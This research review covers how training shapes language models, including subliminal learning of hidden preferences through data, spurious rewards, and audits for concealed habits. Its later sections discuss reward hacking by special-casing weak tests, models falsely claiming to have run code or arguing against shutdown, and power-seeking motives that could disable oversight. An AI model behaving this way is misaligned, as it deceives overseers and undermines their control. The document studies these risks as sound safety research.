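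The training text contained almost no references to the teacher's preferred animal. The experimenters removed every passage that mentioned any animal on a long list, then asked a much larger language model whether the remaining passages referred to the preferred animal, even subtly. It flagged 0.29 per cent of them, compared with 0.09 per cent of the passages for control students, whose teachers had no preference.

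The teacher's probabilities were more closely related to the trait than the text was. In the bear experiments, bear-related words appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the untuned model. When Tang and colleagues restricted training to the ten most likely tokens and excluded 43 tokens for animal names, transfer fell sharply but didn't disappear when teacher and student were the same model. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Much of the transfer between different models in this version may therefore be direct copying of the teacher's probabilities for animal words, which a reader of the text can't see.

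### What the numbers carry

Animal names can't explain the results of the number-list experiments. To find out what does, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. They then replaced every number in the untuned model's answers with a random draw from those frequencies. The new lists matched these frequencies, but each number was independent of the prompt and of the other numbers.

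In Pythia, students trained on the substitute lists showed 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer, across four animals and three versions of the model. In OLMo, they showed 5 to 36 per cent. Transfer depended on which numbers were common. When the experimenters reassigned the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits, transfer fell to near the control level in five of six comparisons.

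Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. Cloud and co-workers shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers, which sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and another group found the same in Qwen and Gemma. Some of the disagreement may come from the length of the lists. The Pythia teachers behind the 40 to 92 per cent figures wrote little more than one number per answer on average, so the order of numbers within a list could hardly matter. Among dog-loving Pythia teachers that wrote longer answers, the substitute lists kept only 11 per cent of the transfer. List length can't be the whole explanation, because the strong OLMo teachers also mostly wrote a single number and their substitute lists still kept little of the transfer. The frequencies of the numbers are enough to transmit a preference in some models, but in others most of the signal is in how the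 numbers depend on the prompt or on one another.

### Equally biased teachers, unequal students

If the data are hard to read, a forecaster might test the teacher instead. Tang and colleagues measured how strongly 102 Pythia teachers preferred dogs, then trained a student from the same model on each teacher's numbers. The teacher's preference accounted for 73.8 per cent of the variation in the students' ranking, so it is a useful predictor that takes very little compute. For six other versions of Pythia trained on the same numbers, it accounted for only 12 to 44 per cent.

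A teacher's preference also does not reliably predict transfer among the strongest teachers. Sixty of the 102 teachers gave "dog" a probability above 0.99, but their students ended up between 0.036 and 0.968. Within this group, the rank correlation between preference and transfer was 0.51, so small differences near the ceiling were informative but left most of the spread unexplained.

How a teacher acquired its preference also affects how much of it students inherit. In the experiments with full probabilities, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on invented documents that mentioned in passing how much people love bears. When the remark came near the start of each document instead of near the end, the teachers' preference for bears was about as strong, but their students inherited far less of it. First-person remarks produced a stronger preference in the teacher than third-person remarks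 did, but less transfer, so a test of the teachers' favourite animal would have wrongly predicted which of those two teachers passed on more. These results come from one small model and one animal, so the effects of position and grammar may not hold elsewhere.

### The dispute over mechanism

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank adapters. As they raised the adapter's rank, transfer grew and then shrank. The wolf student named wolves in 1.0 per cent of its answers at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When they trained all of the model's parameters, transfer vanished. They propose that a small adapter has to reproduce the teacher's digits in a compact way, and that doing so also reproduces the teacher's preference.

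In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also got no transfer from full fine-tuning in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trace the effect to a steering vector, a fixed list of values that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. A gradient step on the teacher's numbers pushes the student slightly along the teacher's vector. They found that this led to a preference with adaptive optimisers such as Adam but not with plain SGD, although SGD fitted the numbers about as well.

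Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison in Pythia-160M with two animals, and searched for a suitable learning rate for each method.

| What the student trains | Optimiser | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapter | AdamW | Yes |
| Low-rank adapter | Plain SGD | Yes, at least as strong |
| All parameters | AdamW | None at any of eight learning rates |
| All parameters | Plain SGD | Yes, but weaker |

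With adapters, SGD needed a learning rate several hundred times larger than AdamW, so earlier failures with SGD may have come from learning rates that were too small. The effect therefore requires neither adapters nor adaptive optimisers, and calling it an "artefact" is too strong. But the result for full fine-tuning comes from a small model, and at the learning rates that worked best, students also became considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. Nief and colleagues are still right that the adapter's rank can determine whether the effect is strong or absent.

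Hadley and Gultepe think the link between the numbers and the animal is accidental, a product of noise in the weights that teacher and student share. They disagree that the numbers have some meaning that connects them to the animal, as they would if a cat-loving model wrote more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the preference, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove noise is the only cause.

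In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that similar preferences often produce similar data, which there would be no particular reason to expect if the links were purely accidental. They gave teachers preferences for colours, cities and animals, and measured how much more likely the student became to give each of 30 possible answers. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's own, including 508 cases where such an answer came from the same group as the teacher's, such as another shade of the same hue.

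Both findings can be right. It may be an accident that a model's internal representation of green favours particular numbers. But if the model represents emerald and green in similar ways, the two will favour similar numbers, and a student trained on those numbers will move towards both colours. Zhao and Zhong's students always started from the same model as their teachers, so their results don't show whether two independently trained models would share the accidental links between colours and numbers.

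### Describing data by meaning or by token

Training data can be described by what the text is about, or by the probability of each possible next token in each context. The first kind of description can't account for subliminal learning, because a list of numbers from a cat-loving teacher is about the same thing as one from an ordinary model. The token probabilities do differ, and several of the experiments measured that difference.

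Zhao and Zhong tested how well two measures, one based on output probabilities and one on internal activity, matched what students learned. For the first, they calculated how similarly two preferences shifted the teacher's probabilities for its first number or other output, which requires no access to parameters. Across twelve settings, this similarity correlated with the pattern of transfer from one preference to another at between 0.28 and 0.72. For the second, they took the change that the teacher's prompt caused in its internal activity, added a scaled-down version to the untrained student, and recorded which answers became more likely. This measure did better in all twelve settings, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81. So output probabilities predict a good deal about which related preferences will grow, and internal activity adds to that.

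Even the teacher's complete output distribution specifies only the student's target. In the formula for a gradient step, it helps determine the prediction gap, while the kernel depends on the student. Tang and colleagues separated the teacher's contribution from the student's by taking teachers and students from 13 stages of Pythia-160M's pretraining and testing every pairing. Numbers generated by teachers at step 85,000 had a large effect on later versions of the model but only a small one on the version at step 85,000 itself.

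Testing the student after training can also mislead. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9 per cent under Qwen's default prompt. An evaluator who used only the default prompt would have concluded that the numbers had not passed on the preference.

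For most pairings of pretraining stages, Tang and colleagues could describe the amount of transfer as a teacher's factor multiplied by a student's factor, with a correction for how close the two stages were. This formula explained 90 to 97 per cent of the variation in held-out pairings. Each entry in the small network's table is likewise the product of one factor for the teacher and one for the student. A forecaster could use such factors without looking at any parameters, but Tang and colleagues obtained them by training students on numbers generated by teachers and measuring the transfer.

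## Measurements that forecast what training will do

Tang and colleagues could predict how strongly a preference would pass from teacher to student, but only after training many students. A developer would rather have the forecast before training, and researchers have tried several measurements for this since 2025. Most use only a model's outputs, one uses its internal activity, and one requires training a copy of the model.

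One measurement may predict whether training will raise or lower a score, while another may predict how high the score can go or how fast it will rise.

### Habits in the answers

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, given the same reinforcement learning on the number puzzle Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent, so the starting scores did not predict the difference.

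The text of the models' answers forecast what training would do. Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to look for four habits in the answers: checking intermediate results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama.

Two models from different companies differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the habits directly. They fine-tuned Llama on worked puzzles that showed the habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning, and Llama caught up with Qwen. Fine-tuning on placeholder text of the same length left it at 30 to 35 per cent. Worked puzzles with wrong solutions but the right habits helped as much as correct ones.

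This is good evidence that the habits matter more than initial accuracy, though only for one puzzle and two models. The habits predict how far a model gets in a run of fixed length, and Llama might have reached 60 per cent in a longer one. Training also doesn't necessarily keep the habits a model starts with. When Llama started with all four, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two.

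### Counting rare successes

An average score doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across problems. Suppose model A always solves half of the problems in a set and never solves the rest, while model B solves each problem in 40 per cent of its attempts. A has the higher average. If both get 64 attempts at each problem, A still solves half of them and B almost certainly solves them all.

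Researchers call the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts pass@k. For a problem that it solves with probability p per attempt, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice they sample n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. One correct answer among 256 gives a pass@64 of 0.25.

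Rare successes matter in GRPO because it compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If every answer in a group fails, or every answer succeeds, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. Model A would therefore learn nothing from this set. With groups of eight, about 98 per cent of model B's groups would contain both successes and failures.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pass@k forecasts the result of reinforcement learning. Developers often start with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and assume that the version that scores best at that stage will also be the best after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues found many exceptions. In one comparison, a model trained for eight passes through the supervised data scored better than one trained for two before reinforcement learning,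 but worse afterwards.

They prepared many versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 12 billion. One set of experiments varied the number of examples and passes, and another varied the choice of examples. They then trained each version with GRPO and compared its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks with forecasts made beforehand. The numbers below are rank correlations, where 1 would mean the forecast ranked every version correctly.

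| Model and what varied | Forecast from average score | Forecast from pass@64 | Forecast from loss on held-out solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, amount of training | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Mistral, amount of training | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama, choice of examples | 0.69 | 0.94 | not comparable |
| Mistral, choice of examples | 0.70 | 0.98 | not comparable |

The held-out loss measures how little probability the model assigns to worked solutions it hasn't trained on, so it too is a behavioural measurement, provided the examiner can see probabilities. The examiner can't use it to compare versions trained on different kinds of examples, because some versions will have trained on text closer to the held-out solutions.

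Predicting the final score itself was harder. Kang and colleagues had to run reinforcement learning on half of the versions to calibrate the forecast for the rest. Even then, among Mistral versions that differed in amount of training, pass@64 explained only 57 per cent of the variation in final scores, plus or minus 32 points.

These are the best results so far for forecasting training from outputs alone. They improve on the usual practice by recording more of the behaviour. Ren and Sutherland could have done the same by looking at the probabilities of rejected responses. But all the versions in each comparison came from the same original model, so their kernels may have been similar, and the method may work less well across models. Kang and colleagues also tried a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, for which the supervised stage raised the score substantially but barely changed the result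 after reinforcement learning. They left that model out of the numerical tests.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a similar relationship for versions of a model from different stages of pretraining. Versions with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

### Whether the starting model sets a ceiling

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already give, but does not enable it to solve new problems. If so, the starting model's pass@k at a large k is a ceiling on what training can achieve.

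One study compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when each problem allowed one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the average success rate on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

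Correct answers reached through bad reasoning could have inflated these figures, so Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems they had solved. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25.

Even if the ceiling exists, it doesn't predict where training will stop. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and each left the trained model's average score more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. The height of the ceiling also depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. A language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would solve every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that correct solutions already appeared within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which a developer can feasibly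 run.

Later experiments found exceptions. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint, but only made existing successes more frequent when applied after supervised fine-tuning. This conflicts with Yue and colleagues less than it seems to, because 32 attempts may be too few for the starting model to overtake the trained one.

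*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. In artificial games where a model had to learn to change its action after its own failures, the outcome depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to contain a success with the new action. A forecaster can estimate that number before training. Suppose a run uses 1,000 groups of eight attempts. An action that succeeds once in 100 attempts will succeed in about 77 groups, and one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will succeed in about one. In the second case, training may have to wait for a chance success, much as evolution waits for a new mutation in Hammerstein's streetcar analogy.

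The formula fitted to thirteen training recipes predicted the outcome of a recipe that lay between the others, but it failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes. On this evidence, the expected number of successes explains why some runs find new behaviour, but developers can't yet use it to forecast what training will do to an unfamiliar model.

Distillation can pass the supposed ceiling. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions had a higher pass@k than its starting version at every k they tested. The teacher supplies successes that the student would rarely or never have produced, so the student's own samples don't limit what it can learn in the same way.

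### Gains from random rewards

If reinforcement learning strengthens behaviours a model already has, the reward might hardly need to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with five kinds of reward. They measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 49.4 per cent before training.

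| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance, with probability one half | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Training Qwen with random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct ones, but doing the same with Llama and OLMo models improved accuracy little or reduced it. Someone who knew only the training data and the reward would have predicted no consistent gain for any of these models and been wrong about Qwen.

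Shao and colleagues looked for an explanation in Qwen's behaviour before training. In 65 per cent of its answers, it wrote a computer program as part of its reasoning, although it could not run one. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, against 28.0 per cent for the others. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing programs to over 90 per cent.

The habit can't explain the whole gain, however. If the two accuracies had stayed the same and every answer had included a program, overall accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points, from 49.4 to 60.9 per cent. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. Training must also have made the answers in at least one group more accurate, or better adapted to the test.

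In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on changes in a response's probability. They show that clipping affects common and uncommon responses differently, and that this can make a common habit more common even when the rewards carry no information. A forecaster could then use the habit's starting frequency to predict whether it will grow or shrink, and the accuracy of the responses that show it to predict whether the change will help.

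Another possible explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8 per cent. Qwen also answered 53.6 per cent of the problems correctly from the partial text. It completed none of the problems exactly on a benchmark newer than the model.

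Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen's performance on them beyond what its starting version seemed able to reach. This is another exception to the proposed ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged performance. Shao and colleagues had already found much smaller gains on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were written after their models' training data ended. Rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

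The size of the original gains is also in doubt because the starting score depends on how the model is prompted. Qwen's base model did much worse with the official chat format than without it, and Wu and colleagues concluded that much of its apparent improvement came from adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar objection to several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing their reported starting scores with official and standardised ones.

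Contamination may not be the full explanation either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's answers are, and that its own training problems didn't overlap with Qwen's listed training data. The lack of overlap rules out memorised training problems, but not memorised test problems, which were Wu and colleagues' concern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations. It leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

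A forecaster could have detected both the programming habit and the memorised problems from outputs alone. Forecasters failed to predict Qwen's gains because they didn't ask the right questions beforehand. A further experiment suggests that examining outputs won't always be enough. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same stored answers, with the same random rewards and identical starting adapters. One version came from the end of pretraining and the other had been trained on a further 5 billion tokens, and their results differed.

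The training data can't account for that difference, so it must come from the models. But the extra tokens had presumably changed the second version's behaviour as well as its parameters. A complete record of each model's probabilities might have been enough to predict its result, so this experiment, unlike the three-parameter network, can't show that parameters matter over and above behaviour.

### Combining the results of earlier training

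A developer who has already trained a model on several rewards can try to calculate what another reward would produce. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, start from a property of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model for a reward r gives response y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z

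where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that the change in log-probability is r(y)/β minus a constant. If a new reward is the sum of two old ones, the changes that the old rewards produced therefore add up too.

Suppose a model initially gives three answers equal probability. Training on one reward changes the probabilities to 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and training on another instead changes them to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. We can predict the result of training on the sum of the two rewards by multiplying each answer's two trained probabilities, dividing by its original probability, and rescaling so that the total is 1. The predicted probabilities are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

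This calculation doesn't involve the kernel, because it describes the best policy and ignores how training reaches it. Real training may stop early or settle on a different policy, and few new rewards are exact sums of old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues report that even without an exact sum, models trained on different rewards often differ in only a few independent ways. The researchers use this to predict the result of a new reward without further training. The forecast needs only output probabilities, but it depends on the earlier training runs having been done.

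### Adding the training data to a model's internal activity

Output-based forecasts mostly concern the skill that a developer is training. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead tried to predict, before training, what side effects a dataset would have on a model, including the kind of hidden preference found in subliminal learning.

They first give each training example to the model and record the activity of every layer at the example's last token. Averaging over the examples gives a list of numbers h for each layer. They then ask the model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and add a multiple of h to the activity as the model works out its answer:

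new activity = old activity + αh

For instance, the share of answers that name a panda is the forecast of how often the model will name one after training, and making this forecast doesn't involve changing the parameters.

Wang and colleagues tested this on datasets that look harmless but shift a model's preferences. These results for Qwen3-14B are the percentages of answers that named the target.

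| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, flagged anything in these datasets. That was almost guaranteed, since Wang and colleagues had already removed examples that such checks would catch. Still, the result shows that internal activity can contain warning signs that are missing from the text.

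The forecast is often much too low. For Reagan it was 76 points too low. For pandas, with the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the forecast was 23.2 per cent, but the trained model named them in 63.4 per cent of its answers. A developer might tolerate a preference that appears in a quarter of answers but not in two thirds.

The method's forecast for New York was wrong even in direction. Training on ordinary data without the hidden preference lowered the city's share to 0.8 per cent, so most of the fall was unrelated to the preference. Compared with that control, the suspect data raised the share by 2.6 points. The method may have detected this small increase but missed the much larger effect of fine-tuning in general.

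The errors in size arise partly because the forecast doesn't account for the length of training. The average h is the same whether the developer goes through the data once or ten times, and adding more examples of the same kind hardly changes it. Only α can represent the amount of training, and there is no rule for setting it in advance. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which a forecaster can't do without already knowing the answer. With eight Reagan examples, the forecast was 15.4 per cent at α = 1, 21.0 at α = 2 and 2.4 at α = 3, where the model had begun to produce nonsense.

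They also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would comply with unsafe requests after training on four other datasets. The errors were smaller, between 0.6 and 7.3 points, but the changes were small too. The method predicted that two datasets of ordinary instructions would do more harm than two of computer code, but the opposite happened.

In the reported cases, the forecast took about 7 to 12 minutes of computing, while training took roughly half an hour to two hours. The forecast usually gets the direction right, so it may be useful as a quick warning, but it can't replace testing the trained model.

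### Training a small part of the model

The remaining approach is to start the training and watch how the model improves. Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest at first may not perform best in the end. We can still learn something about the model's current state from how fast it improves early on.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for habits that ordinary tests miss. They hypothesise that a model takes up a behaviour more readily if it already has the habit somewhere. They train a model on examples of a behaviour, updating only a small random part of a low-rank adapter, usually for 100 steps. Every few steps, another language model scores how strongly the behaviour shows in answers to new questions. They divide the final score by the score the model reaches when the whole adapter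 is trainable. A result of 1 means training the small part worked as well as training the whole adapter, and 0 means it had no effect.

They tested this on five matched pairs of models based on Qwen3-8B. In each pair, one model had an unwanted habit that appeared only in narrow circumstances, and the other didn't. The habits were agreeing with faulty reasoning, leaving out risks, stopping a task early, arguing against being shut down, and recommending tempting quick fixes. Ten kinds of prompting, with 100 answers per model for each, did not distinguish the models with the habits from their partners.

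Training only 5 per cent of the parameters did separate them, and in all five pairs the model that had the habit showed it more strongly than its partner. The gap was usually widest when Kane and colleagues trained 3 to 10 per cent, though for the habit of stopping early it was widest at 10 to 50 per cent. With far fewer trainable parameters, neither model learned anything. The gap closed as the fraction approached 100 per cent, because both models could then learn the behaviour from the examples.

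An auditor won't normally have a partner model for comparison, so Kane and colleagues also trained each of the five models on examples of all five habits. Four learned their own habit almost completely with 5 per cent of the parameters, and the other habits much less. The exception was again the habit of stopping early, which none of the models learned well.

The method also worked on habits that Kane and colleagues hadn't put into the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Their test prompts didn't elicit this, but a large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that did. The same search had found none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the adapter trainable, the model reached 0.64 of full uptake for false claims about running code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

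The matched pairs are stronger evidence than the Qwen3.6 result. Developers probably train their models hard against angry outbursts and recommending drugs, and that alone could make those behaviours slower to learn. A behaviour may also be quick to learn because it is simple or close to what the model normally does. In a matched pair, both models receive the same examples, so the difficulty of the behaviour can't explain the gap between them.

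The right fraction of parameters also varies. Gemma3-27b-it, a Google model, tends to express distress in long conversations. Recovering the full effect took 15 to 25 per cent of the parameters in a comparison with other models, but Kane and colleagues judged 5 per cent sufficient in a comparison with other behaviours. An auditor would have to try several fractions, with suitable controls for each.

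Kane and colleagues say they haven't shown the method to be a reliable auditing tool. They don't know how often it would raise false alarms or miss a real habit. It needs examples of the suspected behaviour, so it can't find a habit that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't reveal the circumstances in which a habit appears. On seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden habits, the method worked with examples that were only related to the habit when 10 to 20 per cent of the adapter was trainable. But Kane and colleagues had chosen models whose habits were already fairly clear, and nobody knows how loosely the examples can match.

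### Whether a training run counts as a behavioural measurement

Limited-parameter fine-tuning is behavioural in one sense, because the examiner measures only the model's outputs. But questioning the model, however extensively, would not give the same measurement, because the examiner has to change the parameters to get it.

The three-parameter network shows how much this adds. The three settings that answer 1 to both tasks are each trained for one step on task 1, with a target of 2 and a step size of 0.05. The examiner can train all the parameters or only b.

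| Setting (a, b, c) | Rise in task 1 answer, all parameters trained | Rise, only b trained |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.21 | 0.200 |
| (0.5, 2, 2) | 0.21 | 0.013 |

When all the parameters are trainable, the speed of learning doesn't distinguish (2, 0.5, 0.5) from (0.5, 2, 2), although their side effects on task 2 differ by a factor of 16. When only b is trainable, the answer rises by 0.05a². The examiner can therefore calculate the size of a from the rise, use it with the original answers to find b and c, and forecast the side effects of further training without reading any parameters. The examiner has to measure the rise early, because if training continues on b alone, all three networks eventually answer 2.

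The same reasoning applies to larger models. For a small plain gradient step, the outputs change by Δf ≈ −ηKg. An examiner who knows the step size and the training example, and can record the outputs before and after the step, can work out Kg on every input tested. Kg is the part of the kernel's effect that can't be calculated from the original behaviour.

Breeders have long done something similar. Suppose a breeder chooses parents that are on average 10 grams heavier than the rest of their generation, and the offspring turn out 3 grams heavier. The heritability of weight is then about 0.3. If the offspring are also bolder, the two traits probably share genes. The breeder learns this by breeding one generation and measuring the offspring, without examining any genes. By contrast, someone who makes the phenotypic gambit tries to predict the offspring's traits from the parents' traits alone.

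By this standard, limited-parameter fine-tuning is a selection experiment that neither counts as a success for the gambit nor proves that it fails. Kane and colleagues' matched models did not behave identically, since the right prompt would have exposed a habit in one of each pair. The tests missed that difference, whereas the three small networks agree on every possible input.

The distinction matters most for outside evaluators, who often can only ask a model questions. Kane and colleagues' method currently requires access to the weights. They point out that some companies already let customers fine-tune models online without seeing the weights, and that such a service could be adapted to train only a chosen fraction of the parameters. An evaluator could then run the experiment on a copy of the model and read only its answers.

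## One trained behaviour, several possible motives

Kane and colleagues' method can test only for habits that somebody already suspects. Deployed models also meet situations that nobody thought to test, and predicting what they will do there is the third question within "can behaviour stand in for parameters?" One approach is to look for the motive behind a behaviour and work out what that motive would lead to in other situations, but quite different motives can produce the same behaviour throughout training.

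### Three motives with the same training record

The behavioural selection model predicts an AI's motives by identifying which patterns of thought, such as working out what the grader rewards and supplying it, contribute most to their own selection. If a pattern leads to well-rewarded actions, training makes those actions more likely and usually reinforces the pattern too.

Suppose a developer rewards a coding model for passing automated tests, and the tests are so weak that the model can earn full marks by writing special cases for them. At least three kinds of motive would lead a capable model to do this.

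| What the model seeks | Why it does well in training | What it might do once deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or something close to it | Special cases earn reward | Find new ways to get high marks, including manipulating whoever gives them |
| Long-term power | High marks make deployment more likely, and deployment offers more power | Disable oversight, or influence how developers train later models |
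| A patchwork of proxies, such as passing tests and pleasing the user | Each proxy went with reward in training | Repeat familiar tricks, with little ability to pursue unprecedented plans |

The training record is the same in all three cases, so a developer who sees only the special cases can't tell how worried to be. Similarly, curiosity, a taste for risk and a desire for status all helped some of our ancestors leave descendants, but today they lead people into very different lives.

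The three motives lead to the same behaviour only if there is a single best-scoring behaviour and the model is good enough to find it whichever motive it has. A model with a patchwork of habits would probably do worse than one that deliberately seeks reward when both the training task and its loophole are unfamiliar. Varied training could therefore separate some of these motives, although a power-seeking model and a reward-seeking one would still have the same reason to take the loophole.

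The theory's author considers it quite predictive in the short to medium term but lists large omissions. It leaves out how a model's own reflection shapes its motives, though reflection might turn out to be their main cause. It also leaves out culture, which explains much of human motivation that selection in the ancestral environment doesn't. Models that remember, keep learning and exchange messages with their copies could acquire new motives after deployment, and an analysis of the original training wouldn't cover them.

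### Some motives are easier to learn than others

Even if two patterns of thought would eventually earn the same reward, training may strengthen one of them much sooner. Suppose that on a given task a model reasons about how to get reward with probability p, and earns r on average when it does. Otherwise it relies on know-how specific to the task and earns l. Its average reward is

R = pr + (1 − p)l

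If one adjustable score controls p and another controls l, each through a softmax over two options, the gradient of R is p(1 − p)(r − l) with respect to the first score and (1 − p)l(1 − l) with respect to the second.

If p is 0.01, r is 0.9 and l is 0.3, these gradients are 0.006 and 0.208. The know-how improves 35 times as fast because the model uses it 99 per cent of the time. By the time l reaches 0.9, p is still about 1 per cent, and reasoning about reward no longer has an advantage.

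Now suppose the developer trains on 100 such tasks. The tendency to reason about reward depends on one score that all the tasks share, while each task needs its own know-how. The shared score gets a gradient of 0.594, the sum of 100 small ones, and each know-how score still gets 0.208. Reasoning about reward becomes the model's usual approach before the know-how reaches even 0.5. But if the know-how also carried over fully from task to task, its gradient would be 100 times larger, and the model would again learn it first.

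The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the large advantage that reasoning about reward has at the start. Still, they show that the rewards alone don't determine which motive wins. A forecaster also needs to know how common each pattern is at the start, which may be visible in the model's written reasoning. The forecaster must also know how far learning on one task carries over to another, which depends on the kernel.

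### Selection among characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining, which comes before any reward, teaches a language model to simulate a large range of characters, or personas, because predicting the next words of novels, speeches and online arguments requires representing the people who produce them. On their account, later training selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant.

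On this account, a developer can predict how training a model to give answer y to input x will generalise by asking what sort of character would give that answer. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. Marks and colleagues apply this to a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. The bird names have no direct connection to the number of states, but a writer who uses them probably lived in the nineteenth century.

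Another example is harder for the behavioural selection model to explain. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. The training included no German answers, so it could not have strengthened the habit by rewarding them. We would expect this result if the model was learning facts about a character.

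The two theories also differ about which dangers are likely. Under the persona account, harmful behaviour is likely to have causes familiar from human characters, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. The behavioural selection model allows for any motive that leads to high reward, even one no person has ever had. Their predictions overlap when a high-reward motive also belongs to a familiar kind of character, such as the schemers common in fiction.

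Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas explain. They imagine a developer who rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch between personas until the user responds. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas had that goal, and selection on behaviour would have produced a goal that we couldn't discover by understanding the Assistant's character.

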